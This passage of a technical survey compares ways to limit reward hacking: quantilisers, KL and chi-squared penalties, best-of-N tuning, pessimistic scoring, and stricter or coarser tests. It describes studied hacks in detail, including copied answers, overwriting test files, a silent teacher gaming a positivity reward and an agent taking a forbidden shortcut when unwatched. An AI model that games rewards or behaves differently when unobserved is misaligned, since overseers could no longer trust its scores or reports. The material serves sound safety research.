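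Both sides are right about different tasks. If people solve a problem properly in 5% of attempts, and the score ranks those attempts highest, a quantiliser with q = 5% will solve it every time and multiply the hidden harm by at most 20. If they solve it once in a million attempts, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and the guarantee becomes worthless unless D is almost perfectly safe. Quantilisation can reliably produce unusually good human work, but it cannot safely produce work far beyond anything in D. The computation needed for sampling matters less than it may have seemed in 2022, since drawing several answers and keeping the best is now widely used, as Sriraman and Block note.

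Another participant in the discussion suggested training a model on its own outputs, so that its typical work gradually improves without ever having to be very unusual. Jermyn answered that a continuous path might still lead from an average human to a dangerous model. That worry is reasonable because the increases compound. If each round keeps the top tenth of outputs and trains the next model on them, one round can make an output at most ten times likelier, but three rounds can make it 1,000 times likelier than in the original D.

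Taylor's bound requires only that the hidden cost of an action have a finite average under D. The claim in a further comment in that discussion, that the guarantee disappears if the cost has no upper limit, is therefore slightly wrong. The average cost is hard to measure in practice when rare disasters dominate it. Suppose one output in a million has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, so that k is again 0.001. Somebody who inspected 10,000 outputs would have a 99% chance of finding no cost at all.

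### Ten bits of optimisation

The share q also measures how much a quantiliser optimises. If no output straddles the cut-off, the quantiliser's KL divergence from D is log₂(1/q) bits, so keeping the top 1/1,024 amounts to 10 bits.

One objection is that a quantiliser is practically equivalent to a full optimiser that can send only a very short message. In a fixed, numbered list of strategies drawn at random from D, about one in 1,024 belongs to the top 1/1,024, so the first of these will probably appear within the first few thousand entries. Its number takes little more than ten bits to write down. An optimiser that can send a message of that length could therefore name a strategy that scores about as well as the quantiliser's.

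The argument also works in reverse if D gives a reasonable amount of probability to every strategy with a short description. The best strategy that fits in ten bits then has a probability not far below 1/1,024 under D, and a quantiliser with a slightly smaller q would do at least as well. On this view, anyone who doubts that limiting a powerful AI to short messages makes it safe should also doubt quantilisers.

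But the equivalence concerns the proxy reward, while the hidden harm depends on the set of programs the ten bits are used to choose from. Choosing among 1,024 programs that careful engineers might have written can multiply the engineers' rate of harm by at most 1,024, whereas choosing among all short programs could select something that no engineer would ever write. The second half of the argument needs a reference distribution of the second kind, which designers would have no reason to trust. So the objection shows that a moderate q is not safe by itself, but it does not refute the bound k/q.

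### Many choices in a row

Applying a quantiliser to each step of a long task can remove the protection entirely. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with two options that people choose equally often, only one of which scores a point. With q = 50% at every step, the quantiliser always takes the scoring option. This at most doubles the probability of any single choice, but it raises the probability of the sequence that scores at every step from about 1 in 10³⁰ to 1. If the harm comes from the combination of choices, as when a hundred lines of code that each look harmless make up a working attack, the agent is no safer than a full optimiser.

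MIRI says that Taylor's paper identifies poor behaviour in repeated games as a weakness of the ordinary quantiliser. The obvious fix is to quantilise whole plans instead of individual steps. In the same task, sampling from the top 10% of complete sequences can make any sequence at most ten times as likely as it is under human play. But the average score falls to about 59 points, compared with 100 for quantilising each step and 50 for human play.

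If the harms of separate steps add up, quantilising each step is less dangerous. The average total harm is at most 1/q times what people would have caused over the same steps, though it still grows with the number of steps. With k = 0.001 and q = 0.1, a hundred steps could cause a total harm of 1, compared with 0.1 for people. An agent that makes decisions faster than people would reach any fixed limit on total harm correspondingly sooner.

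A quantiliser might also build an agent that maximises the score, and the restriction would not apply to anything that agent did. MIRI argues that a quantiliser can avoid this, whereas an agent that merely seeks a good enough score might not. If people would build such a maximiser once in a million tries, a quantiliser with q = 1% will do so at most once in 10,000. The protection is weaker for an agent whose ordinary work includes improving AI systems, because building a successor is then a common action in D. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing actions when it modifies itself or builds another agent.

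### Ordinary acts with large effects

Taylor identifies another weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. For example, postponing a meeting might prevent a disaster or cause one, through a chain of events that nobody foresees. Human behaviour could then involve large hidden harms that equally large hidden benefits cancel out.

Suppose half of the actions in D have a hidden reward of 100 and the other half −100, so the harms and benefits average to zero. If the harmful half has the higher proxy reward, a quantiliser with q = 50% samples only harmful actions. Taylor's bound still holds, but counting only the harms gives k = 50, so the bound allows an average cost of 100. In Carey's terms, the upper limit u on the hidden reward is 100, and the last term of the guarantee subtracts the full 100.

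This worst case arises only if the large effects correlate with the score. If they are unrelated to it, the kept half contains as many good accidents as bad ones, and the quantiliser does no worse than people. Designers may find that plausible for an agent that writes routine code, but it is harder to believe for one that trades shares or negotiates treaties, where other people respond to what it does and the highest-scoring actions may provoke the strongest response.

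*Quantilization* (2024), a reference page, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The objection about large effects shows why an exact version would be hard to trust outside narrow tasks. A rough version is easy to build, since a programmer can draw 100 answers from a language model, rank them and pick one of the top ten at random. Calculating what that protects against requires an estimate of how much harm the model does without the ranking.

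## Staying close to a trusted policy, and distrusting unfamiliar outputs

Most developers who restrict a model penalise distance from the reference distribution instead of using a quantiliser. They usually do this in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a language model trains on the score of a reward model that has learned from people's choices between answers. Because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, its score should be most accurate near the language model's starting point.

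### The policy that a KL penalty favours

With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

Σ p(x) · R(x) − β · D(p ‖ p₀)

where R is the proxy reward, p the policy and p₀ the reference distribution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Adding a little probability to output x changes the total at the rate

R(x) − β · ( log [ p(x) / p₀(x) ] + 1 )

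At the best policy this rate is the same for every output, since otherwise moving probability from one output to another would raise the total. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy still never produces anything that the reference could not, but nothing like the quantiliser's 1/q limit applies. If a hack scores g points more than an honest answer, its odds against that answer grow by a factor of exp(g/β).

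In the earlier programming example, copied answers score 10, sound programs 8 and partial solutions 5.

| Policy | Partial | Sound, either method | Copied | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 50% | 49% | 1% | 6.42 |
| β = 2 | 18% | 78% | 4% | 7.12 |
| β = 1 | 4% | 83% | 13% | 6.87 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.1% | 47% | 53% | 3.79 |
| β = 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0.13 |

As β falls and the KL penalty weakens, true reward rises a little and then collapses, as it did when best-of-N drew more candidates. Even at the best β, near 1.6, true reward averages only 7.15, compared with 7.84 for a quantiliser with q = 50%. The quantiliser multiplies the probability of every output it keeps by the same factor, so a hack becomes no likelier relative to the others. Under a KL penalty, higher-scoring outputs still gain probability relative to lower-scoring ones, even when the difference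 in score is tiny, if β is small. At β = 0.02, a hack that scores just 0.1 more than an honest answer becomes 148 times likelier relative to it.

Developers sometimes reset the reference to the current policy partway through training, so that the penalty measures only the change since the last reset. If each round reaches its optimum on the same score, k rounds apply the factor exp(R/β) k times and produce the same policy as a single round with penalty weight β/k. Four rounds at β = 2 would raise the share of copied answers from 4% to 53%, even with the penalty weight unchanged. Resets can still help in practice. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resets improved a summarising model and led training to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

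Ackermann and colleagues also note that the KL penalty slows training, and that the developers of some recent models dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking a mathematics answer. Their alternative lets the policy move freely but penalises steep gradients. They reason that if two similar answers get very different scores, one of the scores is probably wrong, so training should prefer broad peaks in the reward to sharp ones. They report better results than with a KL penalty, both on human preferences and on mathematics. But the theory covers only sharp peaks, so the method might not avoid a broad flaw, such as a reward model overrating every long answer.

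### Why an average can hide a rare hack

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of p(x)/p₀(x), which grows slowly, so an enormous increase in the probability of a rare output adds little to it. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself, minus 1:

χ²(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(x) · [ p(x)/p₀(x) − 1 ]

The two measures can disagree about which of two policies has moved further.

| Change from the reference | KL | Chi-squared |
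|---|---|---|
| Drawing only from the better half of the outputs | 0.69 | 1 |
| Producing a one-in-a-million hack 1% of the time | 0.08 | 100 |

The harmless change is eight times larger than the dangerous one when measured by KL divergence, but a hundred times smaller when measured by chi-squared divergence.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies each reference probability by a factor that rises linearly with the score, not exponentially, and drops outputs for which that factor would be negative. In the programming example, a penalty just weak enough to eliminate partial solutions leaves copied answers at 3%. The average true reward is then 7.74, higher than any KL penalty achieves in this example.

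Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more general reason to prefer chi-squared. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in familiar behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When they trained simulated self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so the correlation seen in ordinary traffic didn't cover it.

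Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, and measure gains over the reference in standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus an error uncorrelated with the true reward. Under the reference policy, this error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A policy at chi-squared divergence χ² from the reference can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the error can add at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy reward. Any further gain must come from the true reward.

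Suppose r = 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, true reward must have risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 ≈ 0.38 standard deviations. With a divergence of 9, the bound is negative, so the policy may be worse than the reference. When the bound is positive, designers who know r can confirm an improvement without measuring the new policy's true reward.

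However, r is hard to estimate because samples tend to miss rare disasters. In the earlier example, one output in a million carries a loss of 1,000, which adds 1 to the variance of the true reward. If the variance was 1 before and the proxy doesn't reflect the loss, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.57, but a typical sample would still show 0.8.

### Penalising the states an agent reaches

When an agent takes many actions in sequence, designers must also decide what the penalty should compare. The usual KL penalty compares the actions the trained and reference policies would take in each state, but small differences in action can add up to a very different outcome. Similarly, a quantiliser applied to each step can lose its protection over a long task. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained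 policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

They therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each state or state-action pair. They can't calculate these differences directly in a large environment, so they train a classifier to tell the two policies' visits apart and derive the penalty from its output. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a gain in true reward.

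Their experiments compared the penalties in several simulated tasks. The figures are true rewards, in thousands for traffic and glucose, and higher is better.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
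| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All of these penalties prevented the disasters in the "No penalty" column. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the KL penalty on actions mostly reproduced the reference policy, while the penalty on visits achieved most of the possible gain for glucose and a small part of it for the pandemic. Penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent for a language model that writes one complete answer, because it visits no further states. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference.

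These comparisons overstate how well every method would work in practice, because each figure uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and designers normally cannot measure true reward. The penalties on visits also worked over a wider range of weights, which matters more to designers who have to guess the weight.

### Choosing how hard to select

A developer who samples several answers and keeps one can adjust the restriction without retraining. To analyse this, Khalaf and colleagues rank possible answers from 0 to 1 by proxy reward. The answer that best-of-N selects has density N · uᴺ⁻¹ at rank u, so a larger N moves the choice towards the top of the ranking. The effect on true reward depends on how true reward changes along the ranking, and they name four cases of this.

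| True reward along the ranking | Effect of selecting harder | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Always helps | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Can help at first, then harms | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Can harm at first, then helps | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | Always harms | Immediate decline |

They state the theorem mentioned earlier, that average true reward changes direction at most once, too generally, for any bounded true reward. Suppose the lower half of the ranked answers are wrong and the upper half are right, except for hacks that fill the top 1% up to the top 0.01%. Best-of-N then gives a right answer 49% of the time with one candidate, 90% with ten, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000, so the average changes direction twice. The theorem holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once along the ranking, as in the table.

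They also propose a sampler called *Best-of-Poisson*. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The result is almost exactly the policy that a KL penalty would produce if rewards were spread evenly from 0 to 1. At equal average proxy reward, its KL divergence exceeds the optimal policy's by at most 0.007. Sampling from the optimal policy directly would require adding up the scores of every possible continuation, which is infeasible. A developer using Best-of-Poisson can imitate a stronger or weaker penalty by changing μ.

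Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the point where harder selection stops helping. It needs a batch of answers with both proxy and true scores, perhaps from an expensive judge that the developer can afford to use once. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves for the setting where the slope of average true reward is zero. It can also tune soft selection, which picks candidates at random but favours higher scores, as the robot controller described earlier does.

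In a test with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring answers. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, tuned soft selection produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test, with small reward models trained on noisy labels, tuning found the peak in true reward where there was one. Where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was to ignore it and sample from the reference policy.

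Tuning can account only for flaws that appear in the calibration batch, so if the batch happens to contain no rare hacks, the tuned setting could be far too aggressive.

### Marking down answers the score cannot judge

The penalties described so far treat all departures from the reference policy alike, whether or not their scores are accurate. *Pessimism* instead lowers each output's score according to how uncertain that score is.

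One source of uncertainty is disagreement among several reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single rule for combining their scores r:

pessimistic score = −β · log [ average of exp(−r/β) ]

β sets how pessimistic the score is. A very large β gives the average of the models' scores, and a β near zero gives the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed, the rule subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean. β can equal the weight of the KL penalty, but it doesn't have to.

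Suppose eight reward models give a program of copied answers 10 points and two give it none. Its average is 8, the same as for a sound program that all ten models score at 8. With β = 2, the copied program's score falls to 3.2 and the sound one's stays at 8. The shortcut using the variance gives the copied program 3.6, close to 3.2, but at β = 1 it gives −0.9, which is lower than any model's score. As with plain averaging, errors that all the models share go unpenalised.

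Yu and colleagues use a single reward model to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small second network to predict, from the answer's text, the representation the reward model forms partway through its layers. The small network is trained only on typical answers, so it tends to predict badly when an answer is unusual. The final score is the reward minus a multiple of the prediction error, and best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score.

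They call this *caution* and describe it as curiosity in reverse. Agents that explore by curiosity earn a bonus for the same kind of prediction error, because it marks situations they have not yet learned about. An exploring agent can try something new and see the outcome, but a developer choosing among finished answers has only a score, which is least reliable for unfamiliar answers.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

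| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. So using the reward model made results worse on those benchmarks, and caution only partly offset this.

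The penalty seems to help partly by favouring answers in the expected format. In one example, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. This helps when hacks look unusual, but a wrong answer in the usual format would pass, and a correct answer reached by an unusual method would lose points.

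The predictor's size and target also matter. A larger predictor matched the representations more closely but gave lower accuracy, since it could predict unfamiliar answers too. Predicting the output of a random network, as one common form of curiosity does, helped much less than predicting the reward model's own representations. The best accuracy at N = 512 with a random network was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's representations.

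Pessimism can also apply to the whole distribution of answers. Huang, Block and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), sample so that the selected answers stay close to the reference policy in chi-squared divergence. Yu and colleagues report that this method stops performance from falling as N grows but rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They say it rarely does better because it treats all unfamiliar answers alike, including good ones.

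### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

A KL penalty works only if extreme scores are rare enough under the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the penalty can fail completely when errors in the score have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such scores 1% of the time, and otherwise follows the reference, raises the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003. The policy can therefore achieve an arbitrarily large proxy reward with almost no penalty. Its true reward hardly changes, because almost all of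 its outputs still come from the reference. If scores were normally distributed, producing values above 1,000 standard deviations 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The paper's tests suggest that the two open reward models it examined did not pose this danger, since their scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found text that scored about 1.9 points above the average answer. Producing that text 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13, which is a very small gain for so large a divergence.

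Designers can rule out this particular failure by capping the score, as any pass/fail test does. But a cap may discard useful information. A trading agent with a capped reward, for example, has no reason to distinguish a large gain from an enormous one. A cap also doesn't prevent ordinary hacks, such as the copied answers that score 10 out of 10.

### A reference that only imitates people

Designers usually trust people, but the reference distribution comes from a model that predicts what people would do. Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% because it cannot rule the action out. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from people's actual behaviour.

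Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap matters most in new situations. An open-minded predictor that has never seen people in a given situation must allow for many things they might do, especially simple ones. Training on a reward can then select whichever of those possibilities scores best.

They prove a version of this for an idealised predictor that includes every computable pattern and gives simpler ones more weight. After an event that has never happened before, the KL divergence incurred by switching to a policy with nearly the highest possible score is bounded by the length of a few short programs, mainly those that describe the reward and the event. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent then acts, or directly on how much human data the predictor learned from. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple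 events that have not yet happened, and it does so extremely slowly.

In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference policy and a simulated student. They trained a second policy from the same model to play the teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the total KL divergence at 10 or 20 for each conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

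The teacher learned to say nothing. If the student was silent too, each empty reply received a neutral 0.5, and once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the language model assigned a higher probability to further ones. Starting the pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher better 85% of the time with a budget of 10 and 89% with a budget of 20.

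With a budget of 10, a policy can reliably produce a behaviour only if its probability under the reference is at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They also found that when conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the divergence per token fell, yet the share of empty replies was at least as large. Low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that behaviour has stayed normal. The experiment doesn't show that the highest-scoring policies are simple in general, so it doesn't confirm the whole theory.

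As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the human demonstrator assigns to it. If one plausible model gives deleting the backups zero probability, so does the reference. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. With high probability, a policy within a given KL distance of this reference is also within that distance of the real demonstrator. But nobody yet knows how to build such a reference efficiently, so they could not test it.

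### When no penalty weight works

Even with a safe reference and no heavy tails, a distance penalty cannot separate hacks from improvements if the right policy is nearly as far from the reference as the hack is. Suppose a cautious reference policy scores 0, the right policy scores 4 at a distance of 2, and a hacking policy scores 10 at a distance of 4. The right policy beats the cautious one only if the penalty weight is below 4/2 = 2, and it beats the hack only if the weight is above (10 − 4)/(4 − 2) = 3, so no weight makes the right policy beat both.

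In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked how often this happens in four small grid games. For each game, they trained a cautious policy in a version without the hack, a hacking policy on the flawed score and a right policy on the true reward. They then tested whether any weight on a penalty for visited states and actions would rank the right policy first. The table gives the share of ten training runs in which some weight did, for policies that move randomly 5% of the time and otherwise take their preferred action.

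| Game | The hack | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Pressing a button that pays points instead of moving the box up | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden short cut when nobody is watching | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | Using a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flipping a switch that makes rocks pay more than diamonds | 0% | 0% |

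For policies that choose actions more randomly, favouring each in proportion to how good it seems, a suitable weight existed in every run of Absent Supervisor but in no run of the other three games.

The test is narrow because it ranks only three policies, and training might find a fourth that improves on the reference without hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues got a large gain from a similar penalty in their tomato-watering task. Still, the outcome in the games depends heavily on the reference. A cautious policy that has barely learned the task is a safe starting point, but most of the behaviour the designers want is very different from what it does.

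Opryshko and colleagues propose restricting which experiences the agent learns from instead of how far its policy can change. When an experience brings a surprising reward, their method simulates further training with and without that experience, and discards it if including it would lead to worse behaviour by the agent's current standards. Across four games and three simulated robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. However, the method needs initial data without hacks, and it won't catch a flaw in the score that already looks normal in that data. They give the example of CoastRunners, where an agent that has learned to value the points along the course has no reason to reject a policy that circles to collect them.

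## Making the reward accept fewer outputs, or draw fewer distinctions

A distance penalty limits how far the policy can go in optimizing a flawed score, but it doesn't change the score. Designers can also change the score itself, either by using a stricter test that accepts fewer outputs or by using a coarser score that treats outputs of nearly equal quality as ties.

### Training as a filter

A pass/fail reward gives accepted outputs a score of 1 and rejected outputs 0. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy therefore favours all accepted outputs by the same factor, exp(1/β), so they keep the proportions they had in the reference distribution. In this ideal case, training makes accepted outputs more likely overall but doesn't change the fraction of them that are hacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) takes this known result as its baseline.

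Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts, passes with a hack in 5% and fails in the rest.

| Penalty weight | Honest | Hacks | Rejected | Hack fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 20% |
| β = 0.2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 20% |

If a stricter test rejects a share a of the hacks that used to pass and a share b of the honest answers that used to pass, the odds that an accepted output is a hack are multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − b). The hack fraction therefore falls only if a is larger than b. In the example, rejecting half of the hacks and a tenth of the honest answers lowers it from 20% to 12%. Rejecting half of each leaves it at 20%, and rejecting half of the hacks but three quarters of the honest answers raises it to 33%.

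A stricter test also makes any harmful output that still passes more common. As β approaches zero, the policy becomes the reference distribution restricted to the accepted set, which makes it a quantiliser with q equal to the reference model's pass rate. If 25% of reference outputs pass, no output becomes more than four times as likely as it was under the reference model, but if only 5% pass, the limit is 20 times. A harmful output that passes both tests is therefore five times as common under the stricter one.

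Li and colleagues measure the fraction of passes that are hacks on each problem and then average across problems, because the fraction over all passes can rise even when training only filters out failures. Suppose a model passes an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard problem 10% of the time, and hacks make up 5% of the easy passes and half of the hard ones. Hacks are then 10% of all passes. If training raises both pass rates to 100% without changing the proportion of hacks among each problem's passes, hacks become 27.5% of all passes. A rising overall hack rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to hack.

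### Leaky and hardened tests for code

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of better tests by training two copies of a small code model on the same 250 short Python problems, for 400 steps and with five random seeds. One copy earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. The other had to pass a separate, automatically generated set of about 105 per problem.

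The leaky tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the hardened tests. On 292 unseen problems, however, the copy trained on the hardened tests had a pass rate only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

The leaky tests seem to have acted as a filter. Of the programs that they rewarded, 14.5% failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Before training, Zhang had drawn 16 samples per problem from the model and flagged 77 problems where wrong programs passed the leaky tests. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those problems failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On 9 of the 11 problems that Zhang checked, the typical wrong output was at least as common among samples that passed the leaky tests before training as after it.

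Longer training runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in the problem, although one of the two comparisons would probably have missed a four-point rise.

The hardened tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them in the main experiment and judged only 48% to be genuinely wrong. Most of the others failed because an extra test was wrong or used an invalid input, or because the program hit a time limit. Hardening removed a lot of undeserved reward but barely improved the models. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so the result may not apply to large agents that can search for a loophole.

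### Why practical training is not a pure filter

Practical training takes many small steps, often without any KL penalty, and Zhang used none. Each step raises the probability of outputs that scored above the model's average on that problem and lowers the rest. This differs from the ideal filter even when the model has separate parameters for every problem. For two accepted outputs with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ grows at a rate proportional to

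(p₁ − p₂) · (1 − V)

where V is the pass rate. The likelier output pulls ahead until nearly everything passes. That helps if the honest answer starts out more common than the hack, and does damage if the hack does.

Real models also share parameters between problems, so a training step on one problem changes the answers to others. If a wrong answer passes on some problems and fails on the rest, training on the first group raises its probability everywhere and training on the second lowers it. Li and colleagues derive a rough rule for the net effect, based on the share of the model's total probability of giving the wrong answer that falls on problems that accept it. The net effect raises the wrong answer's probability when this share is larger than the current pass rate. (The full rule also weights each problem by how strongly its training steps affect the others.) If the share is 60%, for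 example, the net effect raises the wrong answer's probability when the pass rate is 30% and lowers it when the pass rate is 80%.

The rule describes only one of several effects, and Li and colleagues found the others to be about as large. Still, the rule predicts that a mistake will spread if it passes on most problems and die out if it passes on only a few, which can't be predicted from the error rate alone.

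### The same number of errors, with opposite results

Li and colleagues tested this in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The 64 prompts asked for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings. The model was a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. On each prompt, the test accepted the correct product and one wrong string, so its error rate stayed constant. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64.

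Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to answer some prompts correctly more often than others, and to occasionally give the wrong answers that the reward accepts. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| | Hack fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After, each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After, one wrong answer accepted on all 64 prompts | 16.0% | 84.0% |

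The 16.0% average is unreliable because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting level. The difference between the two ends of the scale is more reliable, and it depends on shared parameters. When Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the transformer, the number of prompts that accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered, and accuracy was 95.9% when every prompt accepted it.

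Whether hacking rises or falls from its starting level depends on the step size, meaning how much each update changes the parameters. The table gives the change in the hack fraction in percentage points.

| Step size | Accepted on one prompt | Accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

With the universal wrong answer, the runs at the three larger step sizes all ended with a nearly perfect pass rate. A developer who saw only the pass rate could not have distinguished the run that added 3 points of hacking from the one that added 60.

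Li and colleagues also added a KL penalty, which brings training closer to the ideal filter. When each wrong answer passed on only one prompt, a penalty of β = 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting level but also cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserves the reference model's mix of hacks and honest answers, even when training would have improved it.

The most practical result concerns which errors to fix first. Li and colleagues prepared a model that gave one wrong answer the test accepted on every prompt, and other wrong answers the test accepted on only one prompt each. One patch stopped the test from accepting the universal answer, and another stopped it from accepting all the prompt-specific ones. Each patch eliminated 64 accepted errors, so counting errors would not distinguish them.

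At a step size of 0.001, accuracy reached 98.7% with the universal answer removed and 90.9% with the individual answers removed, a gap of 8 points. At 0.003 the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55. The pass rate was at least 97.3% under both patches, so it would not have shown this difference. A comparison model with separate parameters for each prompt had a gap of 6 points. Sharing parameters across prompts seems to account for most of the gap at the larger step size but little of it at the smaller one.

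The experiment could explain why Zhang saw no growth in hacking while other researchers have seen a lot. Each of Zhang's leaks belonged to a single problem, whereas overwriting the test file works on every problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which models could overwrite the test file. Six models first trained on examples of which 1.2% contained hacking. Two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward then collapsed. Li and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured how widely such errors are shared in a full-sized language model.

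### Narrower tests that train worse

Contrary to the filter model, a test that rejects more hacks can make training worse even if it still accepts every honest answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on long sums with decimals, using a test that also accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Almost every answer soon passed, and accuracy stopped improving. They then halved the accepted range by keeping only the part above the right answer, or only the part below. The new test accepted every correct answer and fewer wrong ones, but training went worse, especially for the larger model.

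Egashira and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the one-sided range to systematically overestimate or underestimate. When the range allowed errors on both sides, neither direction had an advantage. Like the 64 errors in the multiplication experiment, these errors did more harm when they all biased the model in the same direction.

Rejecting honest answers usually causes less damage than accepting hacks. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues trained two models while rejecting every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both still improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. But if a test rejects every answer to some class of problems, the model cannot work around the test and learns nothing about those problems.

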